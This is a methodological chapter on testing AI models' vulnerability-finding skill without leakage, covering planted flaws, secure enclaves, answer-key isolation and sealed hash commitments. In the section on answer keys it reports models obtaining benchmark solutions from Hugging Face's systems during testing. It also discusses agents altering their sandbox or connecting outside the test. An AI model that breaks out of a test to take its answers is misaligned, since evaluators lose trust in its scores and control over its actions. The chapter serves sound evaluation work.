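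The competing systems and the fuzzer all failed to trigger the same two of the three invented-protocol flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues explain that the input had to pass through calculations such as encryption, which the language models kept getting wrong. A person reading the code could see the error at once, but proving it required getting those calculations right. An evaluator who counts only working proofs of concept would record both flaws as undiscovered, even if a model had pointed to exactly the right line.

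Other signs of planting make the flaws easier to find. Three of the planted flaws were backdoors that the organisers had marked with the word "flag", as in hacking competitions. Five more were the same mistake repeated in one long function of the proxy program shadowsocks, so they were closer to one test than to five. When systems had to examine a set of recent changes, the sets with a planted flaw had between 163 and 1,407 changed lines, and those without one had at least 3,232. A system could have identified the sets with flaws by counting lines, although there is no sign that any did.

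One of the 63 was probably not new. The organisers based a challenge on the 18 July 2013 version of the Java logging library Log4j, and its flaw let an attacker inject expressions that the library would evaluate. This matches Log4Shell, a widely publicised vulnerability disclosed in 2021, which a language model would almost certainly have read about. The evaluator therefore has to check where every flaw in a planted set came from, including those that other people contributed.

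#### Fourteen flaws in Nginx

For the semifinal, the organisers planted flaws in the web server Nginx and rewrote the project's history to remove helpful commit messages. After the round, they released the whole challenge, with explanations of the flaws, inputs that trigger them, and fixes. In *HonestCyberEval*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2024) turned 14 of these flaws into a benchmark and argued that the release was too recent for the answers to be in the tested models' training data.

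Ristea and Mavroudis's test requires much less than discovering a flaw. They gave each model the harness, the name of the sanitizer error it had to cause, and the files containing the flaw, and they fixed the other 13 flaws so that those would not distract it. With up to 15 attempts per flaw, o1-preview solved 13, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini each solved 10, and o1-mini solved only one. These models are now old, and newer ones may have trained on the published solutions.

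Some of these flaws also depend on features that the real Nginx does not have. One requires a request with a non-standard "-r" option that makes the server read a file backwards. Another requires a web address that begins with "/old/" and is more than 2,000 characters long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the right address but never made it long enough to trigger the flaw.

Organisers who publish all their answers after a round need new flaws for the next. They could instead publish half as examples and withhold the rest, so that later models face some of the same flaws and scores can be compared across rounds. The withheld flaws stay usable only if the test is secure enough that nobody trains a model on them.

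### Old flaws in new software

The maintainer of curl heard that the general idea for the final was to put old flaws back into the projects where they had occurred. The organisers did not do this for curl. A restored flaw is natural, because a developer once wrote it by accident, but a model may have read the advisory, the fix and articles about it. Porting is a compromise in which the evaluator takes a published flaw from one program and writes the same mistake into another that does a similar job. ZeroDayBench, a benchmark from early 2026, has 22 tasks built this way and tests models at five levels of information about the flaw.

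Once an evaluator ports a flaw into a new program, a model gains nothing from having memorized which file of the original contained it. The model may still have memorized what the mistake looked like and what sort of input triggered it. If the evaluator copies the code closely, even the original proof of concept may work with small changes.

Whether this remaining knowledge counts as leakage depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Human researchers also find flaws by looking for known mistakes in new places. Spengler, for example, recognised the fix for Dirty Frag because he knew Copy Fail. Finding a ported flaw is fair evidence that a model can recognise a known kind of mistake in unfamiliar code, but weak evidence that it could have found Copy Fail, which required connecting three harmless changes made over six years.

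Porting or planting a flaw can also let a model find it by recalling the original code. If the altered program is popular open-source software, the model's training data probably contains many copies of the unaltered version. The model may detect that a length check is missing from a function simply because it has memorized the version with the check. The answer to the test has never been public, but the unaltered code has, and comparing it with the altered code reveals the flaw.

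To test whether knowledge of the original flaw helps the model, an evaluator can port two groups of flaws into the same programs, one disclosed before the model's training cutoff and one disclosed after it. The groups should match in type and difficulty. To test whether knowledge of the new program helps, the evaluator can port the same flaws into well-known software and into software the model cannot have seen.

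| | Program the model knows | Program the model has not seen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Original flaw disclosed before the cutoff** | Both kinds of memory can help | Only memory of the flaw can help |
| **Original flaw disclosed after the cutoff** | Only memory of the program can help | Neither can help |

Success in the bottom-right cell is the cleanest result. Comparing the other cells with this one helps estimate how much each kind of memory adds, although familiar software may also be easier to understand for legitimate reasons. By the earlier calculation, each group needs about 100 tasks to detect a gap of 20 points, so ZeroDayBench's 22 tasks are far too few to divide into four groups.

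In a small benchmark, evaluators can check for memorization by running each task with different amounts of information. If a model succeeds only when given a hint about which component is flawed, it clearly did not recall the flaw's location. If it succeeds just as often without the hint, either the flaw was easy to find or the model already had an idea where to look, and the evaluator should read the transcripts to find out which.

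### Code that was never public

Most software is never published. Banks, hospitals and manufacturers write programs for their own use, and their developers fix security flaws that no outsider hears about. A company's own records could therefore provide naturally occurring flaws, along with their histories, in code that the model could not have learned from public sources.

The company would build the test from its past security fixes, as in a temporal holdout, but would not need to search for the earliest public mention of each flaw. Because the company has already fixed the flaws, no embargo limits the time for testing. Software the company has retired is even safer to use, because a leak could not expose a running system.

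Evaluators would still have to rule out hidden exposure. Private programs usually contain open-source components, and a flaw in one of these may have a public CVE, so evaluators should accept only flaws in code that the company wrote itself. Contractors may also have reused the program's code for another client or put parts of it online.

The third is the AI coding assistants that many companies' programmers now use, which may already have sent both the flaw and the fix to a model's developer. The company should report which assistants had access to the code and on what terms, and the evaluator should prefer projects whose programmers never used an assistant from the developer of the model being tested.

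Private code also tends to contain different flaws. A business application is more likely to let one customer see another's invoices than to write past the end of a buffer, and no sanitizer will report an exposed invoice. To tell whether a finding is real, the grader needs the company's access rules and often a working copy of its databases and login system. A high score on such a target would be weak evidence that an AI can find flaws in a browser or a kernel.

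Nobody outside the company can repeat the test, so readers have to trust whoever had access. An independent evaluator could inspect the code on the company's premises, check a sample of the flaws and publish their types and sizes without the details. Companies may hesitate to allow even that, because old flaws are embarrassing and sometimes provide clues to current ones. The drug companies that gave CASP unpublished structures risked less, since a protein structure doesn't show how carefully a company treats its customers' data.

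An evaluator who cannot get a company's records can plant flaws in private code instead. The model cannot have memorized the original program, but the planted flaws may again look artificial.

### Whether planted flaws predict success on natural ones

A planted test is useful for comparing models if it puts them in the same order as a test on natural flaws would. Evaluators can check this directly. They choose several programs and collect natural flaws that became public after the cutoff of every model in the comparison. They then plant an equal number of flaws of the same types in the same versions of the programs, run every model on both sets with the same budget, and rank the models twice. Spearman's rank correlation measures the agreement:

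ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

With seven models, ρ must reach 0.786 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the two rankings can differ only slightly. If the model that ranks first on planted flaws ranks fourth on natural ones, and the three behind it each move up a place, ρ just meets this threshold. The models should also be of similar strength. Adding a few very weak ones raises the correlation, because almost any test would rank them last, but it doesn't help in choosing between the leading models.

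The AI Cyber Challenge allows a rough version of this check. Team Atlanta scored highest for discovery and found the most real flaws, according to Carney. Theori scored highest for discovery on Java programs and found the most real flaws in Java. FuzzingBrain, which placed fifth for discovery, also did well on real flaws. Its *Impact at a Glance* reports six, about a quarter of the 25 that Zhang, Park and colleagues count for all seven teams.

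This is encouraging but not strong evidence. Some systems stopped working partway through the final and then found neither planted flaws nor real ones, so differences in reliability alone could make the two rankings agree. The Java result is the stronger of the two, because nearly all the Java challenges came early, when most systems were still running.

The real flaws also differed in kind from the planted ones. Of the 15 that the teams found in Java programs, 14 made the program run out of memory or stack space. The planted Java flaws included several that let an attacker run commands or write files outside the intended directory. Some maintainers do not treat crashes as vulnerabilities. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library that reads Office documents and accounted for four of the 15, warn users to expect any type of exception. Agreement between results on the two sets shows at most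 that a system good at finding planted flaws is also good at finding crashes.

Even if planted and natural flaws ranked the models in the same order, the success rates could differ. Every model might find about 80% of the planted flaws but only about 10% of the natural ones. An evaluator estimating how many real flaws a model would find has to report the two rates separately and should not use the planted rate as a forecast.

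An easier way to check whether the planted flaws look artificial is to have security experts try to spot them before any model is tested. The experts see pairs of code samples, one with a planted flaw and one with a natural flaw of the same type, and say which is planted. If they were only guessing, they would be right about half the time and would get 60 or more out of 100 pairs right less than 3% of the time. If they do that well, the evaluator should ask what gave the planted flaws away and rewrite them.

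The evaluator can also give a language model the whole target and ask which code looks like it was added later, without mentioning security. If the model picks out the planted flaws, a model under test could find them the same way, and its score would partly measure how well it spots code that does not belong.

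## Keeping the targets secret while the model is tested

An evaluator who has planted flaws in a program, or borrowed a company's private code, still has to show that program to the model. The evaluator can run an open-weight model on their own machines, but the leading commercial models run on their developers' servers, which receive both the target and the findings. A developer could instead give the evaluator a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but these are among the developer's most valuable secrets, and a thief could use them to run the model without its safeguards.

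Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem, where each side needs something the other wants to keep private. The evaluator needs to use the model's weights, which the owner wants to protect. The owner needs to know that the evaluator stays within agreed limits, and the simplest way to check is to monitor what the evaluator sends, which the evaluator wants to keep private.

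Evaluators often settle for partial secrecy. ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, requires every developer it tests to agree not to keep the tasks, but still calls the tasks it sends them "semi-private". Bucknall and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 was therefore tested only on the semi-private set, never on the fully secret one.

### Contracts, site visits and intermediaries

Under a no-logging contract, usually called zero data retention, the developer processes each request and then discards it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it does not keep their prompts or the model's responses, and that it does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. The evaluator has to trust the developer to do this, and Bucknall and colleagues are not sure that an outsider could verify it.

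Such a contract may also be unavailable for the models that evaluators most want to test. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, whose prompts and responses the company keeps for at least 30 days by default, and longer if they are part of a safety investigation. Eligible customers can temporarily get zero retention on the Fable models for their internal business applications, but an outside evaluation may not qualify.

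Anthropic keeps the data because some misuse is visible only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. A vulnerability test consists largely of such requests, so a safety monitor is more likely to flag it than ordinary use. The resulting investigation could extend how long the data is kept.

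Both companies are developing monitoring that leaves the data under the customer's control. With OpenAI's version, the company would see only the category and severity of suspected misuse. The evaluator would still have to trust that the servers work as described.

With on-site testing, the evaluator takes the target to the developer's premises and runs the model there, ideally on a machine with no network connection. This protects the weights, but the evaluator has to trust that a machine the developer set up keeps no copy of the target. Destroying the machine's disks afterwards would reduce the risk, if the developer agrees. Bucknall and colleagues similarly object that most proposals for giving evaluators deeper access keep the weights on the developer's servers, which leaves the test exposed.

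A neutral intermediary could hold both the model's weights and the targets. Developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation, and both sides would have to agree on an intermediary they trust. Holding both would also make the intermediary unusually attractive to attackers.

### Enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how two parties can use an enclave in place of a human intermediary. A program inside the enclave runs the evaluator's test on the developer's model weights, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

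Both parties first need to know which program is running. They find out through attestation:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.
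3. The enclave creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and the chip signs a report containing the hashes and the new public key.
4. Each party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those it expects. It also checks that the report includes a random number it has just supplied, which rules out an old report.
5. If everything matches, each party sends its data through a channel that only this enclave can decrypt.

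Attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded exactly this software, but not that the software does only what it is supposed to do. To check that, somebody has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that its hash matches the attested one.

This is awkward when the code is a trade secret, as a developer's code for running its model often is. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each party hide parts of its code, as long as the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out.

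### The pilot of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test of this kind on a proprietary model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists four partners: OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software; AVERI, an institute for auditing AI; MLCommons, a consortium that maintains benchmarks; and the Singapore AI Safety Institute.

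The evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025, on a single NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in Google's cloud. The enclave held the model's weights, the code to run it and the evaluators' prompts. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of MLCommons' safety benchmark, AILuminate. They covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and violent crime. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

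According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or responses in the pilot evaluation of Gemini, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses to their prompts. The technical report gives no scores, so the pilot is evidence only about the method.

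In the pilot, "double-blind" means that each party's property is hidden from the other. In CASP, by contrast, the predictors do not know the answers, and the assessors do not know whose predictions they are scoring. AVERI's graders knew which model they were grading. A vulnerability test could be double-blind in the pilot's sense and still use a flaw described on many websites in the model's training data, because the enclave prevents only future leakage from the test.

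#### Overhead and remaining trust

Trask and colleagues put the loss of computing speed at under 5%, a figure they take from NVIDIA engineers in 2023. Later measurements suggest that this is realistic if the software is set up well. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on up to eight newer GPUs with the protection on and off, and found a loss of about 1–3% with suitable settings and 30–40% with standard ones. The GPU computes at full speed, but encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction sent to it, so software that sends many small instructions slows down most. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, but they describe their settings in enough detail for others to repeat the comparison.

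Getting people to agree on a computation takes longer than running it. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used a public model and five public questions. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the data and run the model.

The more serious reservation is that an enclave's users must trust the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not to conspire against them. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider and also owned the model, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. The evaluators could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because replacing Google's proprietary parts with open-source ones would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also could not independently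 rebuild the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys.

These facts, all of which Trask and colleagues disclose, mean that the pilot protects well against accidents, such as a log of prompts ending up in a training set, but less well against a developer determined to cheat. Accidents are probably the greater danger. An evaluator worried about cheating could rent the enclave from a company with no stake in the result, as in the 2024 rehearsal, which ran on Microsoft's cloud. The hardware itself could still be attacked. *Attestable Audits* (2025) mentions several kinds of hardware attack, including side channels, which reveal secrets through clues such as timing.

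### Long agent runs on large models

The pilot's model received prompts and returned answers. An agent that looks for vulnerabilities compiles the target, runs it and writes test inputs, often over hundreds of steps. The best agents also use much larger models than the pilot's.

| What a vulnerability test needs | Closest demonstration | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret weights and a secret test | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one GPU | A leading model |
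| A very large model | GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs | Secret weights |
| A model spread over several machines | None in these trials | Trask and colleagues leave it to future work |
| An agent with tools | None in these trials | Rules for code that the agent writes |

The GLM-5.1 test is an encouraging sign that enclaves can run large models. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that the think tank Pour Demain ran this open-weight model in an enclave provided by their company, Tinfoil. The enclave slowed ordinary use by 6.7%. The slowdown was 33% with tools attached for inspecting the model's internal activity, but a vulnerability test does not need those tools.

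The agent's tools are a harder problem. In the pilot's procedure, both parties approve the code before the enclave runs it, but an agent writes new code at almost every step. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help in cybersecurity tests, because a model that altered its own sandbox would change the hash and halt the machine. This seems too optimistic, because the hashes only describe the software when it was loaded. They also warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash. An agent with the same access could presumably do so too.

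Putting only the model in the enclave may be simpler. The target would stay on the evaluator's isolated machine, and an encrypted channel would carry the agent's commands and their results between that machine and the enclave. The developer would see neither the target nor the findings, and the evaluator could watch everything the agent did. But some developers may refuse, because they would be unable to monitor a model with strong hacking skills and probably reduced safeguards. Until somebody demonstrates an arrangement like this, evaluators of the largest commercial models will mostly have to rely on contracts or site visits.

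### Keeping the answer key away from the model

A model can obtain the answers to a test even if the test is kept secret from its developer. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 its models obtained benchmark solutions during testing from the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe says that OpenAI should probably have air-gapped the test (cut it off from every other network), though he did not know the details of the set-up. Stephen Casper of Harvard adds that OpenAI does not appear to have monitored the test well. Both criticisms are reasonable, but an evaluator should not depend on isolation alone when the model is good at finding ways past barriers. It is safer to assume that the model may get out, so the answer key should not exist on any connected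 machine until scoring.

Many graders check a proof of concept against the fixed version of the program, but that version is itself a form of answer key. During the run, the agent should have only the flawed version and a sanitizer. After the agent stops, the evaluator copies its findings to an offline machine that holds the fixed version and the answer key.

The evaluator also has to prevent stray copies of the answer key. One may remain in an email, an automatic backup or a shared document, and an employee who asks a commercial AI assistant to tidy up the key sends it to the assistant's developer. If the evaluator publishes a hash of the key beforehand, the key can stay offline and readers can still check later that nobody changed it.

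### Rules for holding unfixed flaws

A key to real, unfixed flaws needs stricter rules than a key to planted ones, because a leak endangers users. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recommend established security principles for evaluators who get access to models, such as sharing information only with those who need it, limiting access in time and assuming that a breach will occur. For embargoed flaws, these principles suggest the following rules:

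1. The evaluator accepts a flaw only if the maintainers already know about it and agree to the test. The test never delays a fix.
2. Besides the finder and the maintainers' security team, only two named people hold the key, so that one can check the other's scoring. Neither of them operates the model, works for its developer or trades in vulnerabilities.
3. The key contains the location, the cause and a minimal proof of concept, but no working exploit.
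4. The holders keep the key encrypted on an offline machine and record every copy.
5. Access ends on a date agreed in advance, no later than the end of the embargo.
6. Before the test starts, the evaluator and the maintainers agree on whom to call if the key leaks.

The model's developer can also end up holding the secret unintentionally. Suppose the model finds a Linux kernel flaw through a developer's service that keeps responses for 30 days. The kernel's embargo lasts at most 14 days, so the finding stays in the developer's logs until the flaw is public. With a 90-day embargo, the developer would normally delete the finding before publication, but only after holding it for a month while users were unprotected. The evaluator should therefore use embargoed flaws only when the model runs on machines the evaluator controls, in an enclave, or with a developer the maintainers have agreed to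 trust.

The evaluator should abort the test if:

- any public text describes the flaw or its fix;
- somebody sees attackers using the flaw;
- the agent connects to any machine outside the test, even if it does no harm there;
- a copy of the key is missing;
- the maintainers ask for the test to stop.

A blocked attempt to reach the internet, like those in MobileCybench, is less serious, but because the flaw is unfixed, the evaluator should still pause the run and read the transcript before resuming it.

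To abort a test, the evaluator first stops the model, then saves the transcript and the findings so far on an offline machine, and calls the maintainers the same day. The maintainers decide whether to release the fix early because they know how many people use the software and how soon those users can install an update.

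## Sealed findings on current software, scored later

An evaluator can also test a model without an answer key, as CAFA does for protein function. The evaluator gives the model the current version of a real program, seals its findings, and waits for maintainers and other researchers to show which were right. Such a test is prospective and does not depend on a stated training cutoff. But the evaluator has to convince outsiders that the findings have not changed since the model produced them.

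### From registration to final score

| When | What the evaluator does | What outsiders see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two weeks before | Registers the model version, prompt, rule for choosing targets, number of runs, budget, limit on findings and scoring dates | The registration |
| Day 0 | Downloads the newest release of each target and records its hash | Nothing |
| Days 0–3 | Runs the model offline | Nothing |
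| Day 3 | Numbers all the findings, seals them in one commitment and gets a timestamp | One hash and the number of findings |
| From day 4 | Has people reproduce the findings, and reports the real ones to maintainers | Nothing |
| As each embargo ends | Opens the finding | The sealed report |
| Months 6 and 12 | Publishes interim scores | Numbers confirmed, rejected and undecided |
| Month 24 | Opens the remaining findings and publishes the final score | The whole list, except flaws that are still dangerous |

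The evaluator must seal the findings before anyone checks them. Otherwise people will drop the findings that prove false, and the sealed list will make the model look more accurate than it was. Sealing takes minutes, so it barely delays the reports to maintainers.

For the runs, an evaluator could copy the set-up that Carlini and colleagues used with Mythos Preview. They put each program in a container without network access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model first rated each of the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies of the model then each took a different file, starting with the most promising, so that they would not all find the same flaw. A final copy judged whether each reported bug was real and important. An evaluator can count this filter as part of the system under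 test and seal only the findings that pass it, as long as they state this in the registration.

Each sealed report should state the exact version of the target, the location and cause of the flaw, and the hash of a proof of concept. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes a suitable format, which the company uses for a public ledger of sealed findings. The format puts the fields in a fixed order with fixed spacing, because a single extra space would change the hash.

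### What a hash can and cannot fix

The evaluator commits to a report by publishing its hash now and the report itself later. Anyone can then hash the report and check that the result matches the published hash. The hash must hide the report until the report is published. It must also be binding, meaning that the evaluator cannot produce a different report with the same hash.

Carlini and colleagues say that they rely on preimage resistance, the difficulty of working back from a hash to a document. That is enough for hiding, but binding needs a stronger property, collision resistance, which is the difficulty of finding two documents with the same hash. Without it, a cheat could write two documents describing flaws in different files, then vary the wording of each until a version of one had the same hash as a version of the other. With an n-bit hash, working back to a document takes about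 2ⁿ attempts, but finding a collision takes only about 2^(n/2), because each new version can match any earlier one. Anthropic's first commitments have 224 bits, so a collision would take about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, attempts, which is far too many to be practical.

Hashing does not hide a report that someone can guess. Suppose a report contains only a file name and a type of flaw. With 60,000 files and 20 types, there are 1.2 million possible reports, and a laptop can hash them all in seconds. The evaluator prevents this by putting a long random value r in front of the document d and keeping it secret until the opening:

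c = H(r ∥ d)

Here H is the hash function, c is the published commitment, and ∥ means joining two strings end to end. If r has 256 bits, someone who guesses the report cannot feasibly check the guess against c.

Some sealed reports are very short. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SB4PHA43 · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026) describes a flaw in wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections, in ten words. Its fields for the location, technical details and reproduction steps are empty, and no field holds a random value. Its identifier and creation time, recorded to the second, make the report's contents harder to guess. But the identifier's eight letters and digits provide at most 41 bits of randomness, and a proper random value would be easy to add.

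### When the seal was made

A hash does not show when somebody computed it. The evaluator should therefore send it to a timestamp authority, an organisation that signs the hash together with the current time and never sees the document. Posting the hash to a public mailing list with several independent archives creates a useful second record.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* shows why the sealer's own date is not enough. The ledger entry is about a flaw in the cryptography library Botan that let an attacker forge a website's certificate. It gives 28 March 2026 as the commitment date, but the sealed text contains a creation time of 14 May. That version of the text cannot have existed in March, and by 14 May the fix had been public for more than five weeks.

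Anthropic (2026) states on its dashboard that commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the date the hash was computed. The company had probably entered an older finding into a new tracking system. It records that the maintainer received and acknowledged the report on 27 March, so the maintainer's emails would be better evidence of the date than the hash.

### Anthropic's April commitments

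On 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes of reports and proofs of concept that they could not yet release. Two were for attacks on web browsers, six were for ways an ordinary user could take over a machine, and three were for reports on cryptography libraries. The others included a bypass of a phone's lock screen. The researchers promised to replace each hash with a link to the document once disclosure was complete, and no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after reporting the flaw.

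They concede that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the file could even be empty. Until they reveal the file, the hash is evidence only that some file existed.

On 17 July, 101 days later, the post still listed all 15 hashes and linked to none of the documents. This was within the 135-day limit for any flaw reported after 4 March. The limit for all flaws reported by the day of the post expired by 20 August, so readers can now check the post to see whether the promise was kept.

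Anthropic has probably disclosed some of these flaws elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues wrote that one of the cryptography reports was about a way to bypass certificate checks, made public that morning. The Botan flaw fits this description, but the ledger lists it under a different hash. The April post also describes a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that runs several simulated computers on one machine. AWS thanks Anthropic for reporting a flaw in one such program, Firecracker, which may be the same flaw, but only the sealed documents could confirm either match.

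Evaluators may also be unable to release a sealed document after the flaw is public. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* describes another certificate forgery, which the company revealed on 2 June. The sealed text mentions other findings that are still secret, so Anthropic is withholding it and nobody outside the company can check the hash. Evaluators can avoid this by sealing each finding in its own document that mentions no others.

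### Sealing many guesses and opening the good ones

Hashing each guess separately does not prevent selective opening, which means revealing only the guesses that proved right. If someone seals 1,000 guesses about where flaws might be, each with a 1% chance of being right, about ten will be right. If they open those ten and never mention the other 990, they will seem very good at predicting flaws.

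Anthropic's ledger offers some protection because the company never removes a hash. Outsiders can count the withdrawn entries, but they never learn the contents of any that Anthropic withdraws before revealing them. The ledger also covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On 2 November 2026 it had 7,349 entries, while the company's models had produced 37,966 candidates. Selecting findings this way is sensible for disclosure, but a score based on the ledger would measure both the model and the people who selected its findings.

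An evaluator should instead make one commitment to the complete numbered list. A Merkle tree does this while still allowing each finding to be opened separately:

1. The evaluator numbers the findings, adds a fresh random value to each and hashes each one.
2. The evaluator joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single hash, the root, remains.
3. The evaluator publishes the root and the number of findings, with a timestamp.
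4. To open a finding, the evaluator publishes the document, its random value and the neighbouring hash at each level. Anyone can then recompute the root.

With eight findings, whose hashes are h₁ to h₈, the root is

H( H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) ), H( H(h₅, h₆), H(h₇, h₈) ) )

To open finding 3, the evaluator publishes h₄, H(h₁, h₂) and the hash of the whole right half. These three values connect finding 3 to the root and reveal nothing about the other seven findings. With 1,000 findings, ten values are enough. The evaluator should put every target into the same tree, because attackers could use a separate count for each program to decide where to look.

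A Merkle tree makes any change to the list of sealed findings detectable, but whoever sealed them can still refuse to reveal them. The registration should therefore state that a finding still sealed on the final date counts as wrong, unless an outside judge has read it and agrees that releasing it would be dangerous.

The evaluator could also run the model twenty times and seal only the best run, so the number of runs and the budget belong in the registration. Each run should have its own entry in the tree, even if it found nothing. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times for just under $20,000, and got several dozen findings besides the 1998 flaw in selective acknowledgements. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but they point out that nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. Someone who reported only that run would understate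 the cost by a factor of about 400.

An evaluator could still run the model in secret before registering. Naming a future release as the target makes this harder, though most of the code in a new release is usually old. It also helps if a second organisation holds the account that pays for the model, because its bills show how many runs there were.

### Four of six dnsmasq flaws

Other people's disclosures can confirm a sealed finding without any judgement by the evaluator. The closest example so far involves dnsmasq, a program that many home routers use to look up internet names and assign network addresses. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), posted on 22 June, reports that the company's tool Codex Security had independently identified code patterns matching four of six dnsmasq CVEs that were later fixed. Two of the four also appear in Anthropic's ledger: CVE-2026-4890, which makes dnsmasq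 hang, and CVE-2026-4892, which according to CERT/CC lets an attacker on the local network run code with full privileges.

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 8 April | Anthropic logs both flaws |
| 14 April | Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, logs CVE-2026-4892 with a deadline of 9 May |
| 7 May | Anthropic's stated date for sealing both findings and sending them to the maintainer |
| 9 May | The maintainer releases the fix |
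| 11 May | CERT/CC publishes the six CVEs |
| 22 May | Anthropic announces its ledger |
| 22 June | OpenAI reports the match |

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-QRYCJNAP · dnsmasq* and *ANT-2026-PCBAKVPB · dnsmasq* give the dates for its findings, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4892 dnsmasq* (2026) gives the date of Red Hat's entry. James's *dnsmasq vulnerabilities, including attacker DNS redirect, privilege escalation, and heap manipulation* (2026) quotes the announcement, which gives the date of the CVEs and mentions that vendors had heard about them beforehand.

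OpenAI's wording implies that its tool found the flaws before the fix, but a statement made six weeks after the disclosure cannot show this. A hash of the findings with an independent timestamp from before 9 May could have shown it. The claim also does not include the number of other patterns the tool flagged, and a pattern that matches a flaw may be much vaguer than a report of the flaw. The match is plausible, since two companies' tools could well find the same bugs, but it is weak evidence of prediction.

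Anthropic's evidence has a similar gap. Its stated sealing date is two days before the fix, but the ledger became public 11 days after the CVEs did. Coopersmith (2026) told the oss-security mailing list about the ledger on 23 May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

Anthropic's dates are also hard to reconcile. Red Hat knew about CVE-2026-4892 more than three weeks before the date Anthropic gives for sending it to the maintainer. For CVE-2026-4890, the ledger dates the maintainer's acknowledgement 16 days before the report. Either some of the dates are wrong or somebody else had already reported the flaws. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* lists several flaws that were fixed before Anthropic reported them, and suggests that other people may have found them first. It mentions an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed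 well before Anthropic reported it.

A match counts as independent only if neither finder knew of the other's work. The security company Trail of Bits checked and reported both dnsmasq flaws for Anthropic, and by June it had assigned its whole research staff to OpenAI's project. Nothing suggests that it passed information between the two companies, but an evaluator should ask about such connections before counting a match.

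Independent matches will also be rare in a well-run test. Once the evaluator reports a flaw and the maintainer fixes it, nobody else can discover it in the current version, so matches can occur only between the sealing and the fix. The evaluator must not delay a report to lengthen that period. Most of the score will therefore have to come from maintainers' replies.

### A test that expects zero

CatastropheBench, from the security company ZeroPath, also runs agents on current software without an answer key. An agent gets the exact version and full source code of a widely used program, and succeeds only if it makes that program run code of the agent's choosing (Valentine, 2026, *Introducing CatastropheBench*). The first seven targets are OpenSSH, Apache httpd, nginx, Apache Tomcat, PostgreSQL, MySQL and Firefox. The agent has no internet access or hints, and the target may have no vulnerability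 that would let it succeed.

The grader ignores the agent's explanation. Each time a target starts, the test software stores a fresh random value inside it, in a file that only the administrator can read. A small helper program in the target prints this value and records that it has run. To succeed, the agent must make the target run the helper and then return the value. Reading the value directly from the file does not count, because it leaves no record that the helper ran. The agent's final attack must also work, unchanged, on at least one other real build of the same release. Broken test runs do not count as failures by the agent, because counting them would produce a false score of zero.

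Valentine calls zero the only acceptable score and wants developers to withhold any model that scores higher. This is a safety rule, not a prediction that models will score zero. Carlini and colleagues had already reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major browser, so a model that strong might well succeed against Firefox with enough time.

A confirmed success would be very strong evidence that a model can discover vulnerabilities, but a score of zero would be only weak evidence that it can't. The dnsmasq flaw that makes the program hang would not count, for example, so a model could find dozens of such flaws and still score zero.

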